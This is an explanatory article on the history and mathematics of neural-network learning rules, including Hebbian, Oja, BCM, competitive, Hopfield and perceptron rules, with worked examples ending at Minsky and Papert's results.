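# Why backpropagation displaced Hebbian and other hand-designed learning rules, and how wasteful it is

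## What is a learning rule, and what makes one local?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, and the strengths of those connections determine what it computes. A useful network has too many connections for anyone to set their strengths by hand, so a learning rule adjusts them instead. A learning rule is a formula for changing each strength after the network processes an example.

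The search for good learning rules goes back to 1949, when the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested how connections between brain cells might grow stronger with use. Many later researchers proposed simple rules that used only signals close to the connection. Since the mid-1980s the dominant method has been backpropagation, which calculates how every connection in the network affects one overall measure of error. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveyed how different families of network compute and learn, and found no alternative that matches backpropagation's combination of scalability, generality and fit with existing hardware.

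### Units, weights and layers

A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came through, and adds up the results. That strength is the connection's weight. The unit then passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function, and the result is its output, or activity. In symbols:

Oᵢ = f(Sᵢ), where Sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Oⱼ

Here Oᵢ is the activity of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from unit j to unit i, and f is the activation function. The simplest choice of f is a threshold, where the unit outputs 1 if the sum exceeds some level and 0 otherwise. The logistic function is a smooth version that rises from 0 to 1. Smoothness matters because methods that rely on derivatives need a usable slope, and a threshold is flat everywhere except at the jump. Most units also add a constant, the bias, to the sum. The bias behaves like a weight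 on an extra input that always equals 1, so it needs no rule of its own.

Units usually come in layers, each feeding the next. For example, Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, used a small network whose input is 28 numbers, the middle row of pixels from an image of a handwritten digit. These feed a layer of 16 units, which feeds another layer of 16, which feeds five output units, one for each digit the network has to tell apart. The network has one weight for every pair of units in neighbouring layers, or 784 in total.

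The two middle layers consist of hidden units. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made backpropagation widely known, defined these as units whose actual or desired states the task does not specify. A training example supplies values for the input units and usually a target, the output the network should produce, but no values for the units in between. Learning is called supervised if there are targets and unsupervised if there are none. The perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early network, also had units between input and output, but people fixed the connections into them by hand. Rumelhart and his co-authors did not count those as true hidden units because they never learned to represent anything.

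### Objective, gradient and gradient descent

To say that a network is improving, one needs a measure of how badly it does. The objective, or loss, is a single number of this kind, which training tries to reduce. A common choice is half the squared difference between target and output, summed over all output units and all training examples:

E = ½ Σ (T − O)²

Squaring the error makes it positive whether the output is too high or too low, and gives large errors disproportionate weight. The half only cancels the 2 that appears when you differentiate the square.

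The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight:

∇E = (∂E/∂w₁, ∂E/∂w₂, …, ∂E/∂wₙ)

Each entry answers a narrow question: if this one weight rose slightly and all the others stayed put, how fast would the loss rise or fall? For the digit network the gradient is a list of 784 numbers. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to its entry:

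Δw = −η ∂E/∂w

Δw is the change in a weight, and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. If a weight's derivative is 3 and η is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.03. Gradient descent is often pictured as walking downhill on a landscape where each location is a setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss. Each step follows the steepest downhill direction at the current location. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope at each step from only a few examples.

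A learning rule can be useful without following the gradient exactly. In *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, a review of theories of learning in the brain, Bredenberg and Savin (2023) explain that if each weight's change is multiplied by the loss's derivative with respect to that weight, and the products add up to a negative number, a small enough step lowers the loss. Many changes meet this condition, including some that point well away from the steepest descent. A rule could therefore, in principle, reduce the loss without ever computing the gradient.

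### The credit assignment problem

Suppose the digit network mistakes a 7 for a 9. Working out which of its 784 weights should change, and in which direction, is called the credit assignment problem. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, compares finding the weights that contribute most to better performance with finding the moves that did most to win or lose a chess game.

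It is fairly easy to tell whether a weight into an output unit should rise or fall, because the unit's output can be compared directly with its target. A weight in the first layer affects the output only through later units, so the right change depends on the weights of all the connections that follow. In a brain, the distances make this harder. In *A Theory of Local Learning*, Baldi and Sadowski (2015) note that if a synapse (the junction between two brain cells) were enlarged to the size of a fist, with distances scaled up to match, the violin bow it helps to control would be 1,000 miles away.

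### What counts as local

A local rule is one that uses only signals present at the connection. That sounds clear until someone asks which signals those are, and Baldi and Sadowski's definition deals with the question by splitting it into two steps. Start by listing the variables that are available at the connection. Then choose a function that combines them into a weight change. Their basic list has three entries, the activities of the two units and the current weight, which gives rules of the form

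Δwᵢⱼ = F(Oᵢ, Oⱼ, wᵢⱼ)

A local rule can also use the receiving unit's target, Tᵢ, if that target is available at the unit. This is a reasonable assumption for output units but not for hidden units, because the data contain no targets for them. So "local" and "unsupervised" are independent properties, though people often confuse them. A rule can use a target and still be local, and it can be nonlocal without one if it depends on activity far away in the network.

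Baldi and Sadowski consider polynomials for the function F, meaning sums of products of the local variables. Most rules in the literature are short polynomials of low degree. Baldi and Sadowski note that a rule is of little use if it only adds separate contributions from the two activities and the weight, so an interesting rule has to multiply at least two of the variables. A sum of separate contributions cannot reflect whether the two units tend to be active at the same time.

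Researchers disagree about which variables a local rule may use. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of rules for networks that communicate in discrete spikes, counts a rule as local if the information it uses is available at the synapse, the neuron or the layer, which allows much more than the three-entry list. Perin and colleagues treat locality as a matter of degree. At the strictest level, the rule for a layer may use only that layer's own inputs, weights and outputs. The next level adds the layer after it, and the loosest adds everything downstream. Even the strictest level lets a weight change depend on other weights in the same layer, which Baldi and Sadowski's basic list rules out.

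Biology does not settle what counts as local either. Bredenberg and Savin call locality "a slippery concept", mainly because nobody knows the full set of chemical signals that a synapse can use. Dopamine, for instance, spreads information about reward widely through the brain. A theorist could therefore reasonably assume that every synapse has access to a signal about how well the whole animal is doing, and still call the learning rule local. So calling a rule local means little until its proponents have said which signals they assume a synapse can use.

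### Why "Hebbian" is a vague word

Hebb's 1949 book proposed, without any equations, that when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, some change makes the first cell more effective at firing the second. This is usually paraphrased as "neurons that fire together wire together". Baldi and Sadowski point out that it combines two separate ideas. The first is locality, which means that the change depends on information at the two cells. The second is correlation, which means that the change depends on how far the activities of the two cells go together. A rule can have either property without the other. Shrinking every weight by one percent at each step is local but doesn't involve correlation. A rule that adjusted a weight according to the correlation between two units elsewhere in the network would not be local.

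Even the correlation part can be interpreted in several ways. In the simplest version, the weight change is the product of the two units' activities. If the activities are 0 or 1, the product is 1 when both units are active and 0 otherwise, so the weight can never fall. If they are −1 or 1, the product is positive when the units agree and negative when they disagree, so the weight can rise or fall. Both are fair translations of Hebb's idea. Another version subtracts each unit's average activity before multiplying, which requires something to keep track of the averages.

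Baldi and Sadowski propose keeping the name "simple Hebb" for the plain product and otherwise talking only about local rules. But people still use "Hebbian" more widely, for a local rule that changes a weight according to the correlation between the activities of the two units it joins. Oja's rule is one borderline case. It adds a correction to the plain product to stop the weights growing without limit. The rule is local, but it isn't Hebbian if "Hebbian" means at most two local variables multiplied together. Al Mubasher and Awad treat it as a stabilised form of Hebbian learning, and most readers would probably agree.

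### Five rules in one notation

Baldi and Sadowski list the best-known rules side by side. Each formula, multiplied by the learning rate, gives the change in the weight from unit j to unit i after one example.

| Rule | Δwᵢⱼ is proportional to | Needed besides the two activities |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hebb | Oᵢ Oⱼ | Nothing |
| Oja | Oᵢ Oⱼ − Oᵢ² wᵢⱼ | The current weight |
| Perceptron | (T − Oᵢ) Oⱼ | The receiving unit's target |
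| Delta | (T − Oᵢ) f′(Sᵢ) Oⱼ | The target, and the slope f′ of the activation function |
| Backpropagation | Bᵢ Oⱼ | The back-propagated error Bᵢ of the receiving unit |

An example shows the main division between these rules. Suppose the sending unit has activity 1, the receiving unit has a logistic activation function and activity 0.8, and the weight between them is 0.5. The target is 0, so the receiving unit is far too active. Simple Hebb changes the weight by +0.8 and Oja's rule changes it by +0.48. Both strengthen the connection that helped produce the wrong answer, because neither formula contains the target. The delta rule changes the weight by (0 − 0.8) × 0.16 × 1, or about −0.13, which weakens the connection.

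The perceptron, delta and backpropagation rules all multiply an error at the receiving unit by the activity of the sending unit. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the longer report that preceded their 1986 paper, stressed this similarity and named their method the generalized delta rule. At an output unit, with squared error as the loss, Bᵢ is the delta rule's error, (T − Oᵢ) f′(Sᵢ). A hidden unit has no target, so backpropagation works backward from the output, computing each hidden unit's Bᵢ from the errors of the units it feeds.

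The dispute over backpropagation is therefore about the factor Bᵢ, not the multiplication or the factor Oⱼ, which is available at the connection. Baldi, Sadowski and Lu (2016), in *Learning in the Machine*, show that Oⱼ already carries all the information about the inputs and the earlier weights that the rule needs. Bᵢ is a single number for each unit, shared by every connection into that unit. In the digit network, 32 such numbers would be enough to guide the updates to all 704 weights leading into hidden units. The problem is that each number depends on the targets, the network's outputs and the weights between the hidden unit and the output.

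This explains why researchers disagree about whether backpropagation is local. The 1985 report says that units can find the gradient "based only on locally available information". Bredenberg and Savin list backpropagation among the nonlocal methods, and Al Mubasher and Awad object that its error comes through downstream pathways and is not directly available at the synapse. Once the error Bᵢ has reached the unit, the rest of the computation is local, and Baldi and Sadowski observe that if Bᵢ counts as a local variable, backpropagation might even qualify as Hebbian. But counting it as local assumes that something has already delivered it. An ordinary computer can read the error from memory, whereas a brain, or a chip that stores each weight at its own connection, would need physical pathways to carry it back.

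### Two ways to arrive at a rule

One way to find a learning rule is to write down a plausible formula, based on biology or intuition, and then use analysis or simulation to find out what a network that follows it learns. The designer can easily make such a rule local, because they choose which variables it uses, but they don't know in advance whether the network will learn anything useful.

The alternative is to define an objective for what the network should learn and derive the rule from it. Bredenberg and Savin call theories of the brain that work this way "top-down", because they start from how synapses ought to change to perform some function well and then look for a match in real biology. A rule derived this way is automatically useful, at least for small steps and to the extent that the objective is a good one. But Bredenberg and Savin note that even for very simple networks, the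 straightforward way of calculating the gradient requires nonlocal information. The mathematics is old enough that, as Baldi and Sadowski remark, Newton or Leibniz could have derived backpropagation.

Perin and colleagues combine the two approaches. They keep the form of a hand-designed rule, in which a short polynomial in nearby variables determines each layer's weight changes, but have a computer search for the polynomial's coefficients. The computer trains many copies of a small network with the current coefficients, measures the loss at the end, and adjusts the coefficients to reduce it. On five digits excluded from the search, rules that could use information from the next layer reached 67 percent accuracy, compared with 71 percent for backpropagation. The search itself used backpropagation, applied to training runs of up to 500 steps.

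## What can Hebbian rules learn?

Hebb proposed his rule as part of a theory of perception and memory. He thought that a repeated stimulus slowly binds scattered brain cells into a "cell assembly", a group that can stay active briefly after the stimulus ends. This activity could produce permanent memories only if it changed the cells themselves, which is why Hebb needed his rule. He guessed that the contacts between cells grow, but said that his theory didn't depend on this. He acknowledged that others had made similar assumptions, and that critics had found them unsatisfactory.

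Since Hebb gave no equations, anyone who wanted to test the theory had to fill in the details. Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956) did this in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, using an early mainframe, the IBM 704. Cell assemblies formed in their simulated network, which started out unorganised, but did not behave quite as the theory required. A single unit that follows the rule is much easier to analyse.

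### Why the weights grow without limit

Take one unit that follows the simple Hebb rule and has a linear activation function, so that its output is just the weighted sum of its inputs:

O = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Δwⱼ = η O xⱼ

Suppose the weight on one input is positive. When that input is large, it raises the output, so the product of the two is large and the weight rises. The next time the input is large, the output is even larger, and the weight rises by more.

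An example with two inputs shows where this leads. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both average zero and have variance 1 (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The average of x₁² is then 1 and the average of x₁x₂ is 0.8. If the learning rate is small, the weights hardly change during one pass through the data, and the average changes are

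Δw₁ = η(w₁ + 0.8w₂)

Δw₂ = η(0.8w₁ + w₂)

Adding the two equations shows that w₁ + w₂ grows by a factor of 1 + 1.8η at each step. Subtracting them shows that w₁ − w₂ grows by a factor of only 1 + 0.2η. With a learning rate of 0.01, after 500 steps the sum is about 7,500 times its starting value, while the difference is only about 2.7 times its starting value. Unless the weights started out almost exactly opposite, they are now nearly equal and far larger than when they started.

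Baldi and Sadowski show that this exponential growth is typical of the simple Hebb rule in linear units. Capping the unit's output does not stop the growth. When they trained a unit with an S-shaped activation function on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, its weights lined up with the average image and kept growing. They also point out that reversing the sign of the rule gives gradient descent on half the total squared output, which shrinks every weight to zero. The ordinary rule therefore performs gradient ascent on that quantity, which has no maximum in a linear unit, so the weights never settle, whatever the learning rate.

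### Oja's rule and the principal component

The direction of the weights in this example carries information about the inputs, even though their size does not. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, found a way to keep the direction and control the size. He began with a remedy that was already common, which was to rescale the weights after every Hebbian step so that their squares add up to 1:

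wⱼ(new) = (wⱼ + ηOxⱼ) / √Σₖ(wₖ + ηOxₖ)²

The biological reason for rescaling would be that a cell's synapses compete for a scarce resource, such as receptor molecules. But the formula is awkward as a local rule, because changing one weight requires the values of all the others.

Oja's contribution was to simplify it for small learning rates. Multiplying out the sum under the square root gives Σwₖ² + 2ηOΣwₖxₖ, plus terms in η² that are small enough to ignore. The first part equals 1, because the weights were rescaled at the previous step, and Σwₖxₖ is just the output O. So the sum is about 1 + 2ηO², and dividing by its square root is about the same as multiplying by 1 − ηO². Applying this to the numerator, and again ignoring terms in η², leaves

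wⱼ(new) ≈ wⱼ + ηO(xⱼ − Owⱼ)

This is Oja's rule. The other weights now matter only through the output O, which the unit has already computed. The term ηOxⱼ is the ordinary Hebbian change, and −ηO²wⱼ is a decay that grows with the strength of the unit's response. Together they keep the sum of squared weights close to 1 without explicit rescaling.

However, *The Zoo of Learning Rules*, a chapter of course notes on neural networks, rates Oja's rule as biologically implausible because it needs the square of the output, which the notes call non-local. This seems too harsh, because the output belongs to the receiving unit itself and even the simple Hebb rule uses it.

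In the two-input example, averaged over the data, the decay term shrinks both weights by the same proportion, ηv, where v is the average squared output. The sum w₁ + w₂ now changes by a factor of 1 + η(1.8 − v) at each step, and the difference w₁ − w₂ by a factor of 1 + η(0.2 − v). The first factor is larger whatever v is, so the difference eventually becomes negligible compared with the sum. The weights then stop growing when v reaches 1.8, which happens when both are about 0.71 or both are about −0.71.

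The output of the trained unit is 0.71(x₁ + x₂), the first principal component of the data. This is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those whose squared weights add up to 1. In the example its variance is 1.8, out of a total of 2 for the two inputs, so one number preserves 90 percent of the variation in both inputs. The same argument works for any number of inputs, with the eigenvectors of the table of average products in place of the sum and difference. These are the directions that the table stretches without rotating, and the weights line up with the one it stretches most. Oja's theorem requires that a single direction has the largest stretch and that the weights don't start exactly at right angles to it. The learning rate also has to shrink gradually for the weights to settle completely.

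In Oja's example of how such a unit could be useful, each input is the same pattern plus random noise that is equally strong on every connection. The weights converge to the pattern, so the unit learns to detect it even if the data contain no clean copy.

One principal component is usually not enough, but units that each follow Oja's rule independently all find the same one. Sanger's rule avoids this by putting the units in order. Each unit learns from what remains of the input after subtracting what the earlier units represent, so the second unit finds the second principal component, and so on. This makes the rule somewhat less local than Oja's, since the change in one unit's weight now depends on the weights of other units. Oja (1989), in *Neural networks, principal components, and subspaces*, proposed another way to extend his rule to a layer. The units together capture the most important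 components, but each unit need not match one of them. He suggested using such a layer as a memory for its inputs, or as one stage in a system that clusters data.

### The BCM rule's sliding threshold

Oja's rule stops runaway growth by making weights decay. Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro (1982), in *Theory for the Development of Neuron Selectivity*, tackled the problem with a threshold. They wanted to explain how cells in the visual cortex become selective, for example by responding strongly to lines at one angle and weakly to lines at others. In the form that the course notes use, the BCM rule (named after its inventors' initials) is

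Δwⱼ = η xⱼ O(O − θ), where θ is a running average of O²

The rule strengthens the connections from active inputs when the output is above the threshold θ, and weakens them when the output is positive but below θ. A weak response therefore makes the unit less sensitive to the inputs that caused it, which never happens under the simple Hebb rule when all activities are positive.

The threshold has to move, because otherwise any response above it would grow forever. Using the squared output makes it move far enough. If all the weights double, the unit's responses double, but the threshold eventually quadruples. Responses that were above the threshold can then fall below it, and the weights shrink again.

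It's less obvious why this makes the unit selective. Suppose two patterns with no active inputs in common arrive equally often, and the unit responds to each with an output of 1. The threshold, which is the average squared output, is then also 1, so nothing changes. If noise pushes one response up to 1.1 and the other down to 0.9, the threshold becomes 1.01. The stronger response is now above the threshold and grows, while the weaker one is below it and shrinks, until they reach 2 and 0 and the threshold reaches 2. This state is stable because a small response to the second pattern would be well below the threshold and die away. Bienenstock and his co-authors proved that, with only two stimuli presented in random order, the unit reaches a state of maximum selectivity with probability 1.

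According to the course notes, experimenters found evidence for a sliding threshold in the visual cortex about 15 years after BCM theory predicted it. That makes BCM better supported as a theory of the brain than most hand-designed rules. The evidence doesn't show that a selective unit is useful for any particular task, because the rule contains no target. The unit's starting weights and chance determine which pattern it comes to respond to most strongly.

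### Competitive learning

Several BCM units that receive the same input could all become selective for the same pattern. One solution is to make them compete through lateral inhibition, in which an active unit suppresses its neighbours. *A framework for plasticity implementation on the SpiNNaker neural architecture*, a paper about a computer designed to simulate brain cells, demonstrates this with a small network in which 16 × 16 input units fed four output units, each of which inhibited the other three. The inputs were images of bars at four different angles. With the BCM rule adjusting the weights, the output units became selective for orientation.

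Competitive learning takes this idea to its extreme by letting only one unit respond to each input. The winner is the unit whose weights are closest to the input, and it alone learns:

Δwⱼ = η(xⱼ − wⱼ)

If the winner's output is 1 and the others are 0, this is the same as changing every weight by ηO(xⱼ − wⱼ), a Hebbian product minus a decay. Each step moves the winner's weights a little closer to the input. Over time they approach the average of the inputs the unit wins, so each unit comes to represent one cluster of similar examples.

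For instance, suppose the inputs are single numbers, half of them near 2 and half near 10, and there are two units with weights of 4 and 7. The first unit wins the inputs near 2 and the second wins those near 10, so the weights move to 2 and 10. But if the weights start at 7 and 30, the first unit wins every input and settles near 6, where there are no inputs, and the second unit never learns. Teuvo Kohonen's self-organising map, also from 1982, arranges the units in a grid and updates the winner's neighbours as well. This makes it less likely that a unit never learns, and nearby units come to represent similar inputs.

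### Hopfield networks

Hebbian rules can also store specific patterns for later recall. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities*, described a network that can recover a complete memory from any large enough part of it. This is called associative memory. You retrieve an item by supplying a fragment or a damaged copy of it, whereas an ordinary computer looks it up by its address.

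The network has N units, each with a state of 1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. Connections are symmetric, so the weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i. To store a set of patterns, the designer applies the simple Hebb rule once to each:

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) × the sum over all patterns of (state of unit i) × (state of unit j)

Two units that usually agree across the stored patterns get a positive weight, and two that usually disagree get a negative one. To recall a pattern, you set the units to a damaged version of it and let them update one at a time. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and becomes 1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative.

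It isn't obvious that this process ever stops, since changing one unit can make others change. Hopfield's argument uses a quantity that he called the energy, by analogy with physics:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢ Oⱼ

The energy is low when units with positive weights between them agree and units with negative weights between them disagree. When unit i flips, the energy changes by −2OᵢSᵢ, where Oᵢ is its new state. The update rule gives Oᵢ the same sign as Sᵢ, so every flip lowers the energy. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually reach one where no unit flips.

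Suppose four units store the single pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), with the factor 1/N left out to keep the numbers simple. The weight between the first two units is 1, as is the weight between the last two, and every other weight is −1. If the network starts from a damaged copy, (−1, 1, −1, −1), the first unit receives 1 from each of the other three units. Its total input is 3, so it flips to 1 and restores the pattern. The energy falls from 0 to −6.

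When a network stores many patterns, they begin to interfere with each other. Suppose a network of N units has stored P random patterns and is currently in one of them. That pattern's own contribution pushes each unit toward its correct state with a strength of about 1. Every other pattern adds a random push of about 1/√N, and together these have a typical size of √(P/N). A unit flips if this interference exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. When P is 0.138N, the typical interference is 0.37, and about 0.4 percent of the units flip at first. Each wrong unit then disturbs the rest. Physicists later calculated that, in a large network, these errors stay contained only up to about this number of patterns. Beyond it, they spread until the network is far from the memory. A network of 1,000 units can therefore hold about 138 random patterns, using nearly 500,000 different weights.

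Even below this limit, the network can settle in a low-energy state that isn't one of the stored patterns. The encyclopedia article *Hopfield network* calls such states false patterns. The exact opposite of each stored pattern is one, because reversing every unit leaves the energy unchanged.

Baldi and Sadowski prove that the simple Hebb rule is the only learning rule for this model that guarantees two symmetries. If you swap 1 and −1 at some of the units in every memory, a network trained on the altered memories will behave just like the original, except for the same swap. The same is true if you renumber the units. But Baldi and Sadowski also complain that the model oversimplifies the problem of learning. A Hopfield network has no hidden units, and each pattern specifies what state every unit should be in, so there is no credit assignment problem.

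*Hebbian-Descent* (Melchior and Wiskott, 2019) summarises the advantages and drawbacks of this kind of storage. Hebb's rule can store a pattern after a single presentation, which gradient descent usually cannot. But presenting the patterns again does not help. In a Hopfield network, another pass through the same memories multiplies every weight by the same factor, which doesn't change the sign of any unit's input. The rule also performs poorly when the patterns resemble one another, because the interference between them no longer averages out.

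### Correlated inputs

The trouble with correlated patterns is not limited to memory. It also affects Hebbian rules when there is a target and the network has to predict it. A simple way to use a target is to set the unit's output to the correct value during training, so that the rule becomes

Δwⱼ = η T xⱼ

Suppose the target for the earlier two inputs, which have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, is T = x₁ − 0.5x₂. A linear unit can reproduce this exactly with weights of 1 and −0.5. But the average of Tx₁ is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the average of Tx₂ is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The Hebbian weights therefore grow in proportion to (0.6, 0.3), and the second one has the wrong sign. Raising x₂ with x₁ held fixed lowers the target, but the target still tends to be high when x₂ is high because x₁ is usually high too.

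Stopping training at the right moment or rescaling the weights doesn't fix this. The best prediction with weights in the ratio 0.6 to 0.3 accounts for only 61 percent of the target's variance, even though a perfect solution exists and the data contain no noise.

The delta rule, Δwⱼ = η(T − O)xⱼ for a linear unit, solves the problem by subtracting the unit's current prediction from the target. Melchior and Wiskott describe a rule of this form as the difference between two Hebbian steps, one with the target as the output and one with the unit's actual output. The average changes are now

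Δw₁ = η(0.6 − w₁ − 0.8w₂)

Δw₂ = η(0.3 − 0.8w₁ − w₂)

Both are zero only when the weights are 1 and −0.5. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, the two rules give these weights:

| Steps | Hebbian rule, output set to target | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.06, 0.03) | (0.06, 0.03) |
| 7 | (0.42, 0.21) | (0.29, 0.09) |
| 50 | (3.00, 1.50) | (0.73, −0.23) |
| 200 | (12.00, 6.00) | (0.99, −0.49) |

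Both rules take the same first step, because the prediction is still zero, so the delta rule also moves the second weight in the wrong direction at first. But as the first weight grows, the unit begins to overestimate the target when both inputs are high, and the error pushes the second weight back down. Under the delta rule, each weight's change depends on how much of the target the other weight already accounts for, while the Hebbian rule updates each weight as if its input were the only one.

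Paul Werbos, who later worked out how to apply backpropagation to neural networks, rejected Hebbian learning for this reason. He recalled realising that it would only measure correlation coefficients and so would not work on problems with several variables. His objection holds when the inputs are correlated with each other, as they are in almost any image or recording. If the two inputs in the example were uncorrelated, the Hebbian weights would grow in the correct direction, (1, −0.5). Baldi and Sadowski prove that a threshold unit can learn any set of input patterns with a Hebbian rule if the patterns are all at right angles to one another. Random patterns are nearly at right angles when there are far more inputs than patterns.

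A network can also remove the correlations first. Sanger's rule turns the inputs into uncorrelated components, and after rescaling these to equal variance, the Hebbian rule with a target would find the right direction. But this works only if the network keeps all the components. If it keeps only those with the most variance, to compress the data, it may discard what the task needs. In the example, Oja's rule reduces the two inputs to their sum, which preserves 90 percent of their variance, but the best prediction from the sum alone accounts for only half the variance of the target. The other half depends on the difference between the inputs, which Oja's rule discards because it varies so little.

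Hebbian rules are most useful for capturing the structure of the inputs, as in compression, clustering and associative memory. They can also help with prediction if the main patterns in the inputs happen to matter for the target, and researchers have built image classifiers from Hebbian layers on that basis. But those patterns may not matter for the target, and Baldi and Sadowski argue that stacking Hebbian layers cannot in general produce the best weights for a task.

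### Do Hebbian rules follow an objective?

A rule designed by hand may later turn out to optimise an objective, as happened with competitive learning and the BCM rule. In competitive learning, moving the winner's weights toward the input is gradient descent on half the squared distance between each input and the nearest set of weights. According to the course notes, Leon Cooper, Nathan Intrator and others showed that the BCM rule's stable states maximise a measure of selectivity.

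A useful learning rule need not be the gradient of any objective, and Oja's rule is an example. If a rule's changes are the gradient of a smooth objective, the effect of w₂ on the change in w₁ must equal the effect of w₁ on the change in w₂, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. For Oja's rule in the two-input example, at weights of 1 and 0, these effects are −0.8η and 0.8η. Even so, as long as the squared weights add up to 1, the rule's average step never reduces the variance of the output, which is a sensible objective.

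Melchior and Wiskott's rule, Hebbian-descent, can be gradient descent in its supervised version but not in its unsupervised one. With squared error, the supervised version is the delta rule without the slope of the activation function and with each input's average subtracted. They show that this is gradient descent on a different loss, provided the slope is always positive. For a logistic unit, that loss is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for yes-or-no targets. In the unsupervised version, a network learns to reconstruct its own input. They proved that this update is not the gradient of any objective, but in their experiments it still converged and reduced the reconstruction error about as well as gradient descent did.

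## Why could early hand-designed rules not train hidden layers?

In 1959 Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron rule for threshold units. Like the delta rule, it compares the output with a target. If the output is correct, the rule does not change the weights. If the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the rule adds the input values to the weights, and if the unit outputs 1 when it should output 0, the rule subtracts them.

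### The convergence theorem

Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, proved that if some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, and every example keeps reappearing, this rule finds a correct setting after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of the examples.

There is a shorter proof than Rosenblatt's. Reverse the sign of every input whose target is 0, so that the weights are correct when every example gives a positive sum. Each correction now adds a misclassified example x to the weights w. Let w* be a correct setting of length 1 that gives every example a sum of at least γ, and let R be the length of the longest example. If the weights start at zero, each correction raises w·w* (the sum of the products of matching entries) by at least γ, so after k corrections it is at least kγ. But w itself grows slowly,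 because the rule only adds x when w·x is zero or negative:

|w + x|² = |w|² + 2w·x + |x|² ≤ |w|² + R²

After k corrections, w is therefore no longer than R√k. Since w·w* cannot exceed the length of w, kγ ≤ R√k, and so

k ≤ R²/γ²

If R is 1 and γ is 0.1, the unit makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples or weights there are.

### XOR

The theorem is no help if no correct setting exists. The standard example is exclusive-or, or XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would have to satisfy four conditions:

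| Inputs | Target | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the top and bottom ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. If you draw the four cases as the corners of a square, no straight line separates the two 1s from the two 0s. A problem is linearly separable if a straight line, or a flat boundary when there are more inputs, can separate the 1s from the 0s.

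The perceptron rule does badly on XOR. Suppose all the weights start at zero and the cases arrive in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). After two passes the weights are −1 and 0 and the bias is 1. From then on the unit misclassifies every case as it arrives, and the four corrections cancel out, so each pass ends with the same weights and bias it started with. Other weights would get three of the four cases right. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, note that on problems that aren't linearly separable the rule keeps changing the weights forever, and often fails to find weights that make few errors even if they exist.

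A single unit with two inputs can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions, all except XOR and its opposite. The fraction quickly becomes tiny as the number of inputs grows. Rumelhart and colleagues describe the underlying limitation this way: networks without hidden units tend to map similar inputs to similar outputs. XOR requires the opposite, because changing one input always reverses the output and changing both leaves it the same.

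Adding one hidden unit is enough to solve XOR. If the hidden unit h outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, the output unit can compute XOR by firing when x₁ + x₂ − 2h exceeds ½. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used XOR to illustrate the limits of a single layer. Hawkins wrote that extra layers could compute any such function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the hidden units.

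### A frozen first layer

Rosenblatt's perceptrons had a middle layer, and he proved that with enough units in that layer, they could handle any classification of black-and-white images. His construction uses one middle unit for every possible image. The unit has a weight of 1 from each point that is on in its image and −1 from each point that is off, and its threshold is the number of points that are on. Only that exact image activates it, so the output unit needs just a positive or negative weight from each middle unit. The middle layer is therefore a lookup table, and a complete one for Rosenblatt's Mark I machine, which had 400 light sensors, would need 2⁴⁰⁰ units, or about 10¹²⁰.

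In practice, Rosenblatt connected the middle units to the image at random, froze those connections, and trained only the weights into the output units. The perceptron rule and its theorem still applied, because the output units had targets. With 512 middle units, the Mark I learned to identify all 26 letters in a fixed position, which was about the limit of its capacity. When his group tried to teach it two typefaces at once, it reached at most about 85 percent accuracy.

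Rosenblatt acknowledged the weaknesses of this design. A perceptron trained to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of the image could not do so in the lower half without further training, because different middle units responded there. It also needed too many units and too many examples. Random features are rarely the ones a task needs, so the obvious improvement was to train the first layer as well.

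### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed networks with fixed middle units and adjustable output weights. They wanted to know what such a network can compute if each middle unit receives input from only a limited part of the image. Among other things, they showed that the network cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each unit receives input only from a region of limited diameter.

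Their proof starts with a long figure that is in two pieces. Redrawing either end alone joins the pieces, but redrawing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces. To classify the figure correctly when only one end is redrawn, the network's weighted sum must rise from below the threshold to above it. The ends are too far apart for any middle unit to receive input from both, so redrawing both raises the sum by the two amounts together, and the network wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the XOR contradiction again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

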